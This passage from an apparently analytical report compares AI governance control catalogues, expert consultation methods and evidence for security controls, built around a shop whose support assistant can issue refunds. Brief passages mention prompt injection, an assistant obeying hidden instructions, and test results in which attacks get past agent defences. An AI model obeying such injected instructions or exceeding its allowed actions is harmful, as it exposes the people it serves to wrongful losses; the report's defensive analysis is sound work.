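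In the last two phases, the team wrote the merged controls and assigned documents to them, ending with 12 controls and 20 documents. It estimated that an organisation handling the three frameworks separately would produce 37 documents, so merging them would mean 45.9% fewer documents. This estimate is the team's own judgement, itemised in an appendix, and has not been confirmed in a working compliance programme. The reduction would be 39.4% with a baseline of 33 documents and 51.2% with a baseline of 41.

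Butt and colleagues also tested whether 12 was the right number of controls. Merging every obligation that concerned the same object, whatever the action, gave eight controls. Merging only within each framework gave 36, each from a single source, which defeats the purpose of combining frameworks. Twelve controls did no better than eight on any of the structural measures. They prefer 12 because the broader controls would combine work that happens at different times and often has different owners, such as assessing a risk and treating it. That is a sensible reason, but their rules cannot determine which distinctions are worth keeping, so someone has to judge.

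### How twelve obligations became two controls

The team's worked example, on data quality, starts with 12 obligations: four from the ISO standard, five from Article 10 of the AI Act and three from the Map function of NIST's framework. All 12 are labelled as data governance obligations that apply at the roadside and in the cloud but not in vehicles, which use finished models and don't hold the training data.

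All 12 have the same object, the dataset, but they require different actions. Some require data that is relevant, representative and complete, while others require the organisation to look for unfair bias. The intent test therefore splits the group into two controls, Data Quality Assurance and Bias Detection and Mitigation. Both use the same document, the Data Quality Report, so the split adds no paperwork.

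In the quality group, Butt and colleagues judge Article 10 the strictest source because it describes data governance in the most detail. The merged control therefore uses its wording and links to the ISO and NIST obligations. It excludes Article 10(5), which allows organisations, under certain conditions, to process sensitive personal data to detect bias. Neither of the other frameworks has an equivalent, and a permission would not fit well in a list of duties.

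Butt and colleagues say that anyone who satisfies Article 10 of the AI Act also satisfies the ISO controls on data. Dhiman (2026) gives a reason to doubt this in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*. The AI Act governs particular systems, the ISO standard governs how an organisation manages AI, and NIST's framework covers risk management across a system's life. A company could thoroughly document the data behind one high-risk model but have no process for its other models. It might then satisfy Article 10 for that model and still fail an audit against the ISO standard.

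Dhiman sees two more differences that crosswalks tend to hide. One is legal status, since a certificate for a voluntary standard does not prove compliance with a law. The other is how risk is judged. Under the AI Act, a system usually counts as high-risk if its purpose is on a list, whereas organisations using NIST's framework assess risk in context, so the same system can be high-risk under one and not the other. Dhiman still proposes a shared set of controls, but would record the result under each framework separately.

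### What a clean link check leaves open

Butt and colleagues wrote software that follows every link from obligation to control to document and back, and it found none broken. The software is useful because a person checking hundreds of links by hand would probably miss some, but it checks only that each link leads somewhere. If someone had linked a rule on staff training to the control for incident response, the check would still pass. The team says that a clean result carries "no information" about whether experts would agree with the links, and they had only planned a study of agreement between separate coders.

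The ISO references in Butt and colleagues' catalogue show how many errors can go undetected. The controls in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 come under nine objectives, as Dhiman confirms, which are numbered A.2 to A.10 in the standard. Butt and colleagues also say there are nine, but their catalogue cites 12, running up to A.18.

| Annex A group | Subject in ISO/IEC 42001 | Control that cites it in UGAF-ITS |
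|---|---|---|
| A.4 | Resources for AI systems | Risk assessment |
| A.5 | Assessing the impacts of AI systems | Risk treatment |
| A.7 | Data for AI systems | Data quality; bias detection |
| A.9 | Use of AI systems | Accuracy validation |
| A.10 | Third-party and customer relationships | Robustness and security |
| A.12 to A.18 | No such groups | Documentation, transparency, human oversight, incident response, supplier assessment |

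Seven of the 12 ISO control groups that the catalogue cites do not exist. Most of the others cover a different subject, which is worse, because a reader who follows the link will find a real control on the wrong topic. For suppliers, the catalogue links to A.18, which does not exist, instead of A.10. The data-quality example is also affected, because the catalogue cites the standard's data-quality control, A.7.4, under bias detection instead.

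With a list of valid identifiers, the software could have caught A.18 but not A.9, which is a valid identifier in the wrong place. Someone would have to check the standard itself to find that error. The 12 controls may still be sensible, but the case for merging them depends on an auditor being able to trace each control back to its sources, and for much of the ISO standard an auditor can't do this.

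There are also smaller inconsistencies. The team excluded the GOVERN 1 section of NIST's framework at the start, yet cites GOVERN 1.3 to 1.5 as sources for its documentation control. It gives the number of obligations merged into that control as 18 in one place and 16 in another. It also reports that all 154 obligations link to a control, but its coverage rates for a deployment with all 12 controls active imply that only 141 are covered, leaving 13 gaps. The method may still be useful, but these inconsistencies show that a perfect traceability score is weak evidence of accuracy.

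### Extending one catalogue instead of merging several

The Cloud Security Alliance made its AI Controls Matrix by adding to its Cloud Controls Matrix. *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix* (Catteddu, 2025) explains that the new matrix labels each entry as specific to AI, specific to the cloud or relevant to both. One of its 18 domains, Model Security, is new and covers matters such as protecting a model's weights.

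In mid-2026 the AI Controls Matrix grew from 243 to 247 control objectives. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) presents the revision as aligning the AI matrix with version 4.1 of the cloud matrix, and describes the AI matrix as a superset of the cloud matrix. A company that already uses the cloud matrix can therefore extend its existing work. But the AI matrix also inherits the cloud matrix's concerns, including data centres and staff devices, whether or not they matter to a particular AI system. Bregkou gives the new total but does not give a reason for each addition.

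Only 13 of the 247 control objectives are in the Model Security domain, though some in other domains also deal with AI. Bregkou mentions one of these, AIS-15, which concerns prompt injection, so the shop would want to read it. The shop could probably skip many of the data-centre controls, because its vendor runs the model.

The Alliance also publishes mappings from its matrix to other frameworks. For each control objective, it records whether the other framework has no gap, a partial gap or a full gap. For ISO/IEC 42001, Bregkou counts 145 control objectives with no gap, 97 with a partial gap and five with a full gap. For the AI Act, the figures are 50, 112 and 85.

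These figures show how much of the Alliance's matrix is present in the other framework, but a company trying to comply with the AI Act would need to know how much of the Act is present in the matrix. A legal requirement that the matrix lacked entirely would not appear in the count. At the launch, Catteddu promised analyses in the other direction.

The summary ratings can also hide large differences in coverage. Bregkou gives four stars for alignment to both ISO/IEC 42001, where 59% of the control objectives have no gap, and AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, where only 28% have no gap. Bregkou's explanation, which may justify the high rating, is that AIUC-1 deliberately leaves 97 of its 104 full gaps to other security standards.

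A crosswalk can also show why a longer catalogue isn't necessarily more demanding. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* maps that version of the matrix to NIST's SP 800-53. It links a single NIST control on managing accounts, AC-02, to 11 entries in the matrix. It links AC-03, which the shop needs to keep customers' orders apart, to three.

### Building controls from a list of risks

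Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman (2025), who work for the AI governance software company Credo AI, began *The Unified Control Framework* by writing 50 risk scenarios, such as a system exposing personal information or a company becoming locked in to one vendor. They drew on risk lists from MIT, NIST and IBM, but some scenarios had no equivalent in those lists, including a group about operational problems such as fitting an AI system into existing software.

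The team wrote at least one control for each risk, more than 100 in total. Many overlapped because good documentation or monitoring helps with several risks, so the team merged them into 41. Each control is linked to an average of 4.1 risk scenarios. The most widely linked controls, such as adversarial testing, are linked to eight.

The team then compared the 41 controls with Colorado's AI Act. No control covered the Act's requirement that companies using high-risk systems disclose any algorithmic discrimination they discovered, so the team added a general mechanism for responding to incidents as the 42nd control. Colorado has since repealed and replaced the Act, as Dhiman notes, so the only law used to test the framework is out of date.

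Users can see from the links why a control might be relevant, which a bare list would not show. But the links rest on the judgement of Eisenberg's team and its colleagues. The team formally interviewed six employees of an AI governance company, and a seventh joined for the implementation guidance. It used Anthropic's Claude to group similar risks and look for gaps in the links, and human experts reviewed the results. The team assumes that each linked control reduces its risk by a non-negligible amount, but acknowledges that it has not measured the reduction and calls this a critical limitation.

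### How much outsiders can inspect

The four projects publish different parts of their work.

| Project | Starting material | Result | Published material |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT scan | 13 documents | 831 mitigations in a taxonomy | The database, the sources, the taxonomy and the items that didn't fit |
| UGAF-ITS | 154 obligations from three frameworks | 12 controls | The obligations, coding rules, decision log, links and software |
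| AI Controls Matrix | The Cloud Controls Matrix | 247 control objectives | The control objectives, mappings, and guidelines for implementation and audit |
| Unified Control Framework | 50 risk scenarios | 42 controls | The risks, the controls, the Colorado mapping and some of the links between risks and controls |

UGAF-ITS is the easiest to criticise because it discloses the most. Readers can look up an obligation, see where it was placed and argue that it belongs elsewhere. The incorrect ISO references are a flaw, but the same mistakes could have gone unnoticed in a paper that disclosed less.

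Readers can inspect the AI Controls Matrix's finished control objectives, but not easily the decisions behind them. Catteddu describes the development as expert-driven and consensus-based, which indicates who took part but not how they decided. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the working group asked outside reviewers whether its implementation guidelines were realistic. The Alliance has also offered a method for mapping the parent catalogue since its *CCM Mapping Methodology* (2018), but mapping begins once the controls exist. An organization that wants to know why the matrix includes AIS-15, or what the group considered and rejected, would need a record of the selection.

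The Unified Control Framework lists all 42 controls and all 50 risks but shows only some of the links between them, so it is hard to check whether a particular risk has enough controls. The MIT team reports what it extracted, but it screened documents informally, so another team could not repeat its choice of the 13 documents with any confidence.

### Gaps, double counting and vague controls

A merged list inherits the gaps in its sources, however carefully they are merged. Most of the documents in the MIT scan are about organisations that build or deploy the most advanced AI. The MIT AI Risk Initiative lists other people whose role in reducing risk still needs study, including customers of an online retailer who must talk to an AI assistant to return a faulty item. In Dhiman's view, the three frameworks behind UGAF-ITS address AI agents only partially.

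Adding a source can expose a gap, as the Colorado law did for Credo AI, but it won't expose a gap that all the sources share. For example, none of these general frameworks is likely to include the shop's daily cap on refunds, so the shop would still need to work backwards from harm after completing any crosswalk.

Double counting is hard to notice when frameworks borrow from each other. If four frameworks copied a control from a fifth, the five recommendations reflect only one independent opinion. The Unified Control Framework, one of the 13 documents in the MIT scan, took many of its risks from an earlier MIT repository. Several of the people who compiled that repository also worked on the scan, so the scan's count of the 42 controls partly reflects the influence of the team's own earlier work. The framework also drew on NIST's risk management guidance, and NIST's generative AI profile is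 another of the 13 documents.

Two catalogues may agree closely because they were built on the same foundation. The AI Controls Matrix aligns best with AIC4, an AI catalogue from Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, with no gap for 85% of its control objectives. Bregkou attributes this to a common foundation, since both extend cloud security controls to AI. The overlap will save work for a company that uses both, but it is weak evidence that the controls are the right ones, because catalogues developed from the same source are likely to be similar. Frameworks with a common origin are therefore better counted as a single endorsement of the controls they share.

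Merging can also leave a control too broad to check. Eisenberg and colleagues concede that some of their controls, such as developing a comprehensive security framework, sum up an entire field. They propose that each organisation write concrete, auditable tasks under each control. Their example is a New York City law on automated hiring tools, which they link to a general control on fairness testing. The law requires a particular calculation of whether a tool disadvantages some groups, so a company could test for fairness in another way, satisfy the control and still break the law. Judging by its title, the control added for Colorado has a similar weakness, because a company could respond competently to an incident of discrimination without disclosing it.

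To catch this, the shop could check whether someone could satisfy the merged control while failing any of the original obligations. Least privilege is a good one to test. Its nearest match in the Unified Control Framework is CONTROL-001, an access control meant to ensure that "only authorized personnel and processes interact with AI systems". That control limits who can use the assistant, but the shop is worried about which systems and actions are open to the assistant itself. Even if the shop gave every employee a separate login, logged each visit and handed an auditor the configuration files that Eisenberg and colleagues suggest as evidence, the assistant's own account could still refund any order to any card.

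## Using expert judgement and public comment to include and rank controls

Taxonomies and crosswalks give the shop candidate controls for its list, but people still have to decide which to keep and which to put in place first. Publishers of control catalogues face the same decisions on a larger scale, and they mostly ask experts, the public or both. An experienced practitioner may know things that a crosswalk would not show, such as that attackers rarely use a certain technique or that a control tends to fail in practice. Experts can also overlook the same things or have something to sell, so a reader needs to know whom the publisher asked and what happened when those people disagreed.

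### Committees, working groups, surveys and open comment

| Method | Who takes part | How disagreement ends | What the public normally sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards committee | Experts sent by national standards bodies | Discussion, then a ballot of countries | The finished standard, usually for a fee |
| Working group | Volunteers and invited specialists | Discussion, with editors writing down what they take to be agreed | The finished document and a list of contributors |
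| Expert survey | People the researchers invite | It need not end, since researchers can report the split | The questions, a description of the sample and the results |
| Open comment | Anyone who writes in | The publisher decides | A summary of the comments, sometimes the comments themselves |

A joint committee of ISO and IEC developed ISO/IEC 42001. Under their rules, consensus means that no important interest keeps opposing a substantial point, so it doesn't require unanimity. A draft standard passes its ballot if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 24 countries voted for a draft and six against, it would pass with 80% in favour. Someone who bought the standard would not normally learn that six countries had objected, or which controls they had objected to.

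The Delphi method is a survey with several rounds. Researchers at RAND developed it in the 1950s for military forecasting. Each expert answers alone, and an organiser then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons. In the next round, the experts can revise their answers or keep them. The organiser stops when the answers settle or reach a level of agreement fixed in advance. Because the experts don't know who said what, a senior manager or a famous professor has less influence than in a meeting.

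Suppose the shop asks seven people to rate, from 1 to 9, how important it is for an employee to approve every refund. Four security specialists answer 7, 8, 8 and 9, and three people from customer support answer 2, 3 and 3. The median is 7, which looks like solid support even though the two groups disagree. When they exchange reasons, they may find that the security specialists were thinking of a $900 television and the support staff of a $6 phone case. In the second round they might all accept approval for refunds above $100, which is a better control than the one the shop asked about. But if the support staff raised their ratings to 6 only because they had seen the group's median, the shop would have closer ratings but no new information about the control. A Delphi report should therefore include the answers from every round and people's reasons for changing them.

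Open comment brings in people the organisers would not have thought to invite, but the number of comments doesn't reliably measure how many people took part or what most of them support. NIST offered a template for comments on specific passages of its Cyber AI Profile, so a trade association with paid staff could easily submit a hundred comments while a small firm submitted none. According to slides for NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), held on 5 May, a separate request for information about agent security received more than 500 responses, which NIST will use in its overlay for AI agents. That number indicates a lot of interest, but NIST staff still have to decide which suggestions become controls.

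### Two surveys on AI safeguards

*Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey on what companies should do if they are trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Of the 92 experts invited from those companies, universities and civil society, 51 replied. They rated their agreement with 50 statements, and on average they agreed with all 50. For five measures, 98% agreed somewhat or strongly: risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous capabilities, third-party audits, restrictions on how customers use a model, and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave).

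Few of these experts objected to any of the measures in 2023. But the survey is a poor basis for ranking the measures, because respondents could support one without giving up another. If the shop surveyed its staff this way about NIST's catalogue, it might well end up with a thousand approved controls and no order in which to implement them.

In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) took 27 measures from a literature review and asked 76 experts how effective and technically feasible each one was. The survey covered four areas of risk: critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Respondents also chose the combinations of measures they would prefer, which meant leaving some out. Three measures did best: reporting safety incidents and sharing security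 information, third-party audits before release, and risk assessments before release. Each had more than 60% agreement in all four areas, and more than 40% of respondents included it in their preferred combinations.

Both surveys are now mainly of historical interest. They predate most of today's AI agents, and they concern companies that build the most capable models, whereas the shop rents one. More recently, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 53 specialists on 105 research areas in *Expert Survey: AI Reliability & Security Research Priorities*. Their survey would help someone funding research more than someone choosing controls for a working system.

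### How much agreement is worth

Agreement among experts shows that informed people find a control sensible and know of no decisive objection to it. Like a count of recommendations, it is weaker evidence that the control works. Uuk and colleagues measured only perceived effectiveness, and the members of a panel may agree because they have all read the same documents.

The size of a panel can mislead for the same reason. If experts tend to make the same mistakes, adding more of them helps less than it seems to. A standard formula from statistics gives the number of fully independent experts that a panel is worth:

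effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of experts and r is the correlation between their errors, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). A panel of 50 experts is equivalent to about eight independent experts if the correlation is 0.1, and about two if it is 0.5. Nobody knows the correlation for the panels described here, but it is unlikely to be close to zero when the experts work in one field, attend the same conferences and cite the same papers. A publisher would often gain more from inviting one person with a different background than from inviting ten more with the same background.

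The mix of respondents can also decide the result directly. In the shop's example, replacing one security specialist who answered 8 with another member of the support staff who answers 3 would lower the median from 7 to 3 without anyone changing their mind. Schuett and colleagues found that respondents from the AI companies agreed with the statements more, on average, than those from universities or civil society, so a different mix would have produced somewhat different averages. Replies from the 41 people who did not respond might also have changed the averages.

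Experts are most useful on questions close to their own experience. A fraud investigator can say how thieves usually cash out a stolen refund, and a support manager can say how long customers will wait before they complain. Neither is likely to know how often the assistant will obey a hidden instruction, but the shop could test the assistant to find out.

### How NIST came to rank outcomes for AI

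The Cyber AI Profile is the best-documented recent case of a publisher ranking AI security measures and then reconsidering. Before publishing the draft in December 2025, NIST released a concept paper in February, held a workshop in April, and ran three public sessions in August and September to identify priorities. By December, NIST counted more than 6,500 people in the project's community of interest, a group of outside professionals who advise on the work. Nine people from NIST and MITRE wrote the draft.

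In the draft, Megas and colleagues ranked each outcome in Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 separately for three uses of the profile: securing an organisation's own AI systems ("Secure"), using AI for defence ("Defend") and resisting attackers who use AI ("Thwart"). With 106 outcomes, this meant up to 318 ranks. A rank of 1, or "high", marked the outcomes most critical to that use, which organisations should typically address immediately if they had the resources. Outcomes ranked 2, "moderate", came next, followed by those ranked 3, "foundational", which were generally important but less urgent. NIST had to add that "foundational" did not mean low priority, and the word is an odd label for the lowest rank because it usually describes what comes first.

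PR.AA-01, on managing identities and credentials, received a 1 for Secure and Thwart and a 2 for Defend. The advice under Secure was that AI systems may need their own identities and credentials so that an organisation can trace what they do. The shop could have learned from this that giving the assistant its own account was among the first things to do.

After assigning the ranks, Megas and colleagues asked reviewers how AI-specific considerations should inform the priority of each outcome. Comments closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST received more than 1,400 on the draft as a whole. According to NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for a public session on 28 April, commenters found the ranking scheme unclear. Some wanted different names for the levels, an extra level or better definitions. Others asked what it meant for one outcome to have different ranks for different uses, and how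 NIST had determined the ranks.

NIST put forward four options:

1. Keep the three levels, improve the definitions and apply them consistently.
2. Add a fourth level for things to do before anything else.
3. Replace the ranks with a rating of how much AI changes the usual security practice: minimally, significantly or substantially.
4. Remove the ranks and keep the explanations and references.

NIST preferred to remove them. Its third option would have rated how much AI changes an outcome rather than how important the outcome is, and an outcome can be vital even if AI changes it little. NIST's slides for the 28 April *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026) show how this could confuse readers. In a mock-up of PR.AA-01, the Thwart entry was rated "substantial" beside a note that standard practices applied, while the Secure entry was rated "minimal" even though it contained advice specific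 to AI. These ratings were probably placeholders, but a hurried reader of a finished profile could easily have mistaken such ratings for priorities.

### Whether to keep the rankings

NIST removed the ranks mainly because the people who would use them were so varied. A hospital, a retailer and a power company have different priorities, as do organisations with new and mature security programmes. NIST thought ranking could work well in a profile for one sector but was difficult in a profile for a technology that every sector uses. It pointed to two earlier technology profiles, on satellite networks and on positioning and timing services, that have no ranks.

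NIST also worried that the Cyber AI Profile might rank an outcome differently from a sector's own profile. An organisation using both would have to choose between them, and organisations in the same sector might choose differently, losing the common language that profiles are meant to provide. AI was also changing so fast that today's priority might soon be ordinary practice, which would make the document look dated. Finally, managers use such documents to justify spending, and a manager who considered an outcome critical might struggle to get money for it if NIST had ranked it 3.

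These are good reasons to distrust a single ranking for everyone, but weaker reasons to have no ranking at all. NIST could have ranked the outcomes for a few specific cases, such as a small retailer with a support assistant, and explained each rank. The draft already allowed organisations to raise or lower a rank to suit their risks and resources, which would deal with many of the clashes. Rapid change affects the explanations too, yet NIST plans to keep them. Budgets are also a reason to keep the ranks, because without them a manager who needs money for an outcome that NIST ranked 1 would lose useful support.

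Users with little money have the most to lose if outcomes are not ranked. NIST accepted in its own essay that ranking can help organisations decide what to do first when resources are limited. In a presentation about the profile, it noted that people who are already busy "could benefit from prioritization". Large companies can pay a consultant to put the outcomes in order, but a small shop without ranks would have 106 outcomes, several columns of advice and perhaps one employee with a few hours to work through them.

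It is also unclear how far the comments support removing the ranks. NIST called removal the most viable option "based on community feedback thus far", yet none of the main themes in its summary is a request for removal, and most are requests to explain or improve the ranks. Some commenters even wanted higher ranks for supply-chain outcomes, according to the slides for NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026) of 12 May. Others may have asked for removal, since the summary doesn't give the number of people who raised each theme. NIST was free to overrule commenters because public comment is advisory. But if the reasons for removal came mainly from NIST's own staff, it would have been clearer to say so.

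The April session is unlikely to show reliably how popular each option was. Participants could answer polls anonymously, which protects people who disagree with their employer or with NIST. But NIST had marked its preferred option on the slides and presented six arguments for it before opening the discussion. In a Delphi study, the experts would have given their first answers before hearing anyone else's view.

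NIST received conflicting comments on AI bills of materials, which list what went into an AI system, such as its model, training data and software. Some commenters considered them necessary for auditing and tracing a system's components, while others wanted NIST to leave them out because the standards and tools were immature. In its *Discussion Essay* (2026) for the session on 12 May, NIST described both positions, drafted an option for each and preferred to define a minimum set of contents. It also conceded that this work might distract from the purpose of the profile. Readers can therefore see which options NIST considered and what drawback it saw in the one it preferred.

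### "Standard cybersecurity practices apply"

A second dispute was about the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply", which NIST used in the draft wherever it had found nothing specific to AI to add. It meant that an organisation's existing security programme was sufficient for that outcome. For example, NIST said that encrypting a model's weights is no different from encrypting other stored data. NIST used the phrase partly in response to the many people who had urged it to build on existing practice instead of inventing a separate discipline for AI.

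Commenters objected that organisations don't share one set of standard practices. A company might already use the term for its own internal rules, and in a regulated industry it might include safety and quality requirements. Others thought the term hid real differences, because ordinary controls may not cover prompt attacks on language models, theft of their weights or risks from their training data. Some proposed minimum standards for specific matters, such as the privileges of AI agents. Commenters also wanted organisations to be reminded to extend their existing practices to AI components, the systems connected to them, and the components' outputs and actions.

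The draft's entry for PR.AA-01 shows why the phrase about standard practices was hard to separate from the ranks. Under Thwart, NIST gave the outcome a rank of 1 because AI would make it easier for attackers to obtain credentials, but it also wrote that standard practices applied. Both can be true, since an existing practice can become more urgent without changing. A reader who took "standard" to mean "already done" would have missed that urgency.

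NIST's preferred replacement is "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified." This is an improvement because NIST would be reporting the result of its search instead of relying on a standard that readers may not share. But NIST also preferred a definition under which the phrase still means that the existing programme is sufficient, which finding no considerations doesn't show. NIST might have found none because it hadn't looked hard enough or because the relevant attack was still unknown.

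A rejected definition would have worked better for the shop. It omitted the claim of sufficiency, and organisations would have had to make sure that their safeguards cover AI components, integrations and "output and action channels". The shop's quarterly review of staff accounts would then have to include the assistant's account.

### What NIST has decided so far

NIST has not announced a final decision on either dispute. On 12 May 2026, two weeks after setting out the options, it told participants that the ranks "may be removed". That month, NIST manager Victoria Pillitteri expected the profile to appear "sometime this summer" if the agency approved it, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026).

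Reports on the two workshops came out in August instead. *Workshop Summary Report for “Cyber AI Profile” Hybrid Workshop #1* (Megas, Patrick and Snyder, 2026) appeared 16 months after the event it covers. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) covers the January 2026 workshop about the draft and lists the profile's stability over time among the themes discussed. That concern fits NIST's argument that ranks would quickly go out of date.

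By mid-November, the project had a new name, and the page for NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* still listed its status as "Reviewing Comments". The latest version available was the December 2025 draft, so anyone using the profile now is working with ranks that NIST would prefer to remove.

A decision on another profile may be a clue to the result. On 2 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a revised draft of its semiconductor manufacturing profile, having removed the tables that rated how critical each outcome was. It listed the removal among the changes it made in response to feedback. NIST had said that ranking can work well for a single industry, and semiconductor manufacturing is one, so its reluctance to rank may extend beyond technologies that everyone uses. Comments on the draft are open until 4 March 2027.

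If NIST removes the ranks from the Cyber AI Profile, the overlays could partly replace them. Megas and colleagues describe the overlays as a way to help organisations prioritise the most critical controls. The overlays are also late, so the shop will have to rank the controls itself for now, perhaps with the help of a small panel.

### Rules for using experts well

People who consult experts should publish the exact question they asked. "How important is least privilege?" is too vague, because one expert may think of employees' logins and another of the assistant's account. A better question would be "Should the assistant be able to refund only orders that belong to the customer in the conversation, if building this takes two weeks and delays the new returns page?" The experts then know which control they are judging and what the shop would give up for it. Estimating the losses and costs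 is a separate task.

The publisher should also describe how it chose the panel, how many people it invited, how many declined and what experience the members have. Naming the members is best, but job titles are enough if people would speak less freely under their own names. For the shop, leaving customer support off the panel would be a serious omission, because those employees know how customers ask for refunds.

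A list of the experts consulted should state their interests beside their names. The vendor of the shop's model may know more than anyone else about prompt injection, but may also prefer controls that the shop has to pay for over changes that the vendor would have to make. A consultant who sells monitoring software has an interest in ranking monitoring first. Excluding such people would waste what they know, so it is better to ask them, disclose the connection and check whether the result changes without their answers.

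Results should include the spread of answers as well as the average. Ratings of 2, 3, 3, 7, 8, 8 and 9 have the same median as seven ratings of 7, but they show that the experts disagreed. For public comment, the nearest equivalent is to report how many separate organisations took each position and what kind they were. These counts would not be votes, but readers could tell a widespread concern from one that a single company raised repeatedly.

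Dissent should appear with its reasons, preferably in the dissenter's own words. For example, the support manager might oppose requiring approval for every refund because nobody works on Sundays and customers will dispute the charge with their bank instead. The shop may still go ahead, but it can then count the disputed charges after three months to see whether the manager was right.

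## Weighing evidence of effect against cost

Even if a panel of experts judges a control sensible, the shop still has to decide whether it is worth the price. To do that, the shop needs an estimate of how much loss the control would prevent and some idea of how far to trust that estimate.

### Kinds of evidence that a control works

The table lists five kinds of evidence, roughly from weakest to strongest.

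| Kind of evidence | How people produce it | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Analogy | Argue that a control that works elsewhere should work here | Treating the control as a candidate |
| Coverage mapping | List attackers' techniques and mark those that the control addresses | Finding gaps and overlaps in a list |
| Laboratory test | Run the same attacks with and without the control | A claim that the control stops these attacks on this system |
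| Field comparison | Compare incidents at organisations with and without the control | A claim that the control goes with fewer real losses, whatever the reason |
| Randomised trial | Assign the control by lot, then compare incidents | A claim that the control causes the difference |

Operating systems have long restricted programs to the files and functions they need. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) argues that AI agents need the same restriction, because a typical agent can use all its tools whether or not the task requires them. The paper also notes that the analogy is weaker in one respect, because ordinary software has a developer who can write access rules, while a person who gives an agent a task in plain English may know nothing about security. This matters less for the shop, since its assistant does a few fixed jobs and its programmers can write the limits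 in advance. The analogy is therefore a good reason to consider AC-06, least privilege, but it doesn't show whether the control would prevent 20% or 90% of the shop's wrongful refunds.

Coverage mappings produce percentages, which are easy to misread. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US non-profit, publishes a catalogue of 18 controls divided into 153 safeguards. *A Critical View on CIS Controls* (2019) criticises the early claims for that catalogue as impossible to check. One claim was that the US State Department had confirmed the controls' value by comparing them with 3,085 attacks it suffered in fiscal year 2009, but nobody had published the data.

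CIS has since explained its reasoning in its Community Defense Model. For each of the five most common types of attack, CIS uses industry data to list the techniques involved, from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, and marks which safeguards defend against each one. Using the second version, CIS (2021) reported that its controls defend against about 86% of all ATT&CK techniques. The cheapest and easiest group of safeguards defends against 78% of the techniques used in ransomware attacks and 86% of those used in hacking web applications.

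The share of ransomware attacks that would fail could be lower or higher than 78%. It could be lower because a technique may count as covered even if the safeguard stops it only some of the time, and because an attacker who finds one technique blocked can try another. It could be higher because blocking a single essential step can stop a whole attack.

A study of Cyber Essentials, a British scheme of basic controls, has a similar weakness. Researchers invented four companies, drew 200 software vulnerabilities at random from a list of ten thousand, and found that 137 could affect the companies. The scheme's controls fully or partly dealt with 98.5% of those. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of field research, gives two reasons to expect the controls to do less in practice. The study's researchers assumed that companies install updates promptly, and real attackers don't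 choose vulnerabilities at random.

Laboratory tests measure whether attacks succeed. *AGENTCAP* (2026) tests software that checks each action an agent proposes before the agent can carry it out. The paper runs the same model on the same 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked cases with and without the check, so any difference should come from the check. The attackers' success rate is not enough by itself, since an agent that refuses to do anything is perfectly secure. *MetaPermit* (2026) therefore also reports how often an agent both stays secure and finishes the user's task.

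Security controls can make an agent much less useful. *APPA* (2026) describes a system that controls how information flows through an agent. In tests on three models, none of 720 attacks succeeded, and the agents completed between 64% and 77% of their tasks. In matched runs without enforcement, they completed 90% to 92.5%, but 30% to 39.5% of the attacks worked. If the shop's assistant became that much less useful, the shop would have to count the honest customers it failed to help as a drawback of the control. The result also doesn't prove that attacks never succeed. Even if the attempts were independent, a true success rate of 0.4% could plausibly produce zero successes in 720 attempts.

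A defence that does well against a fixed set of attacks may do worse against people who study it and adapt. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers have made their models more robust, but attackers still get past the safeguards at a high rate.

### What insurance claims show about ordinary controls

Insurers and brokers have some of the best field data, because a claim usually means that a company lost money. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, published in 2023, matches companies' answers to a security questionnaire with a year of US claims, from November 2020 to November 2021. For each yes-or-no question, the analysts calculated a "signal strength":

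signal strength = P(incident | control absent) / P(incident | control present)

P stands for probability, and an incident is a claim or a notice of an event that might have led to a claim. A signal strength of 2 means that companies without the control were twice as likely to report an incident as companies with it.

| Control | Signal strength | Companies that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that enforce secure settings on systems ("hardening") | 5.58 | 96% |
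| Management of administrator privileges on staff computers | 2.92 | 35% |
| Target of fixing high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.19 | 24% |
| Phishing exercises at least once a year | 1.76 | 89% |
| Target of fixing critical flaws within seven days | 1.57 | 53% |

If hardening alone explained its signal strength of 5.58, it would prevent 82% of incidents (1 − 1/5.58). But 96% of the companies had it, so the comparison depends on the few that didn't, and those companies may have been careless in other ways. The controls alone also don't easily explain the figures for fixing flaws. Critical flaws are worse than high-severity ones, so fixing them quickly should matter more, yet doing so has the lower signal strength. The higher figure may reflect that a company that fixes even high-severity flaws within a week is probably well run in general. Marsh McLennan tested each control in isolation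 and warns against multiplying the results, because companies that have one control tend to have others.

The measured effect of multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, depends on whether researchers study accounts or companies. A Microsoft study of individual accounts found that it reduced the risk of compromise by 99%. Among Marsh McLennan's companies, using it for remote logins, administrators and sensitive systems together had a signal strength of only 1.44, equivalent to a 31% reduction. The question about administrators had a signal strength of 0.85 by itself, meaning that companies that required the extra proof for them reported slightly more incidents. This is more plausibly because companies under frequent attack adopt the control sooner than because attackers prefer companies with better logins. To explain the gap between accounts and companies,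 *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* suggests that organisations may apply the control unevenly and that a global broker's clients may face more capable attackers.

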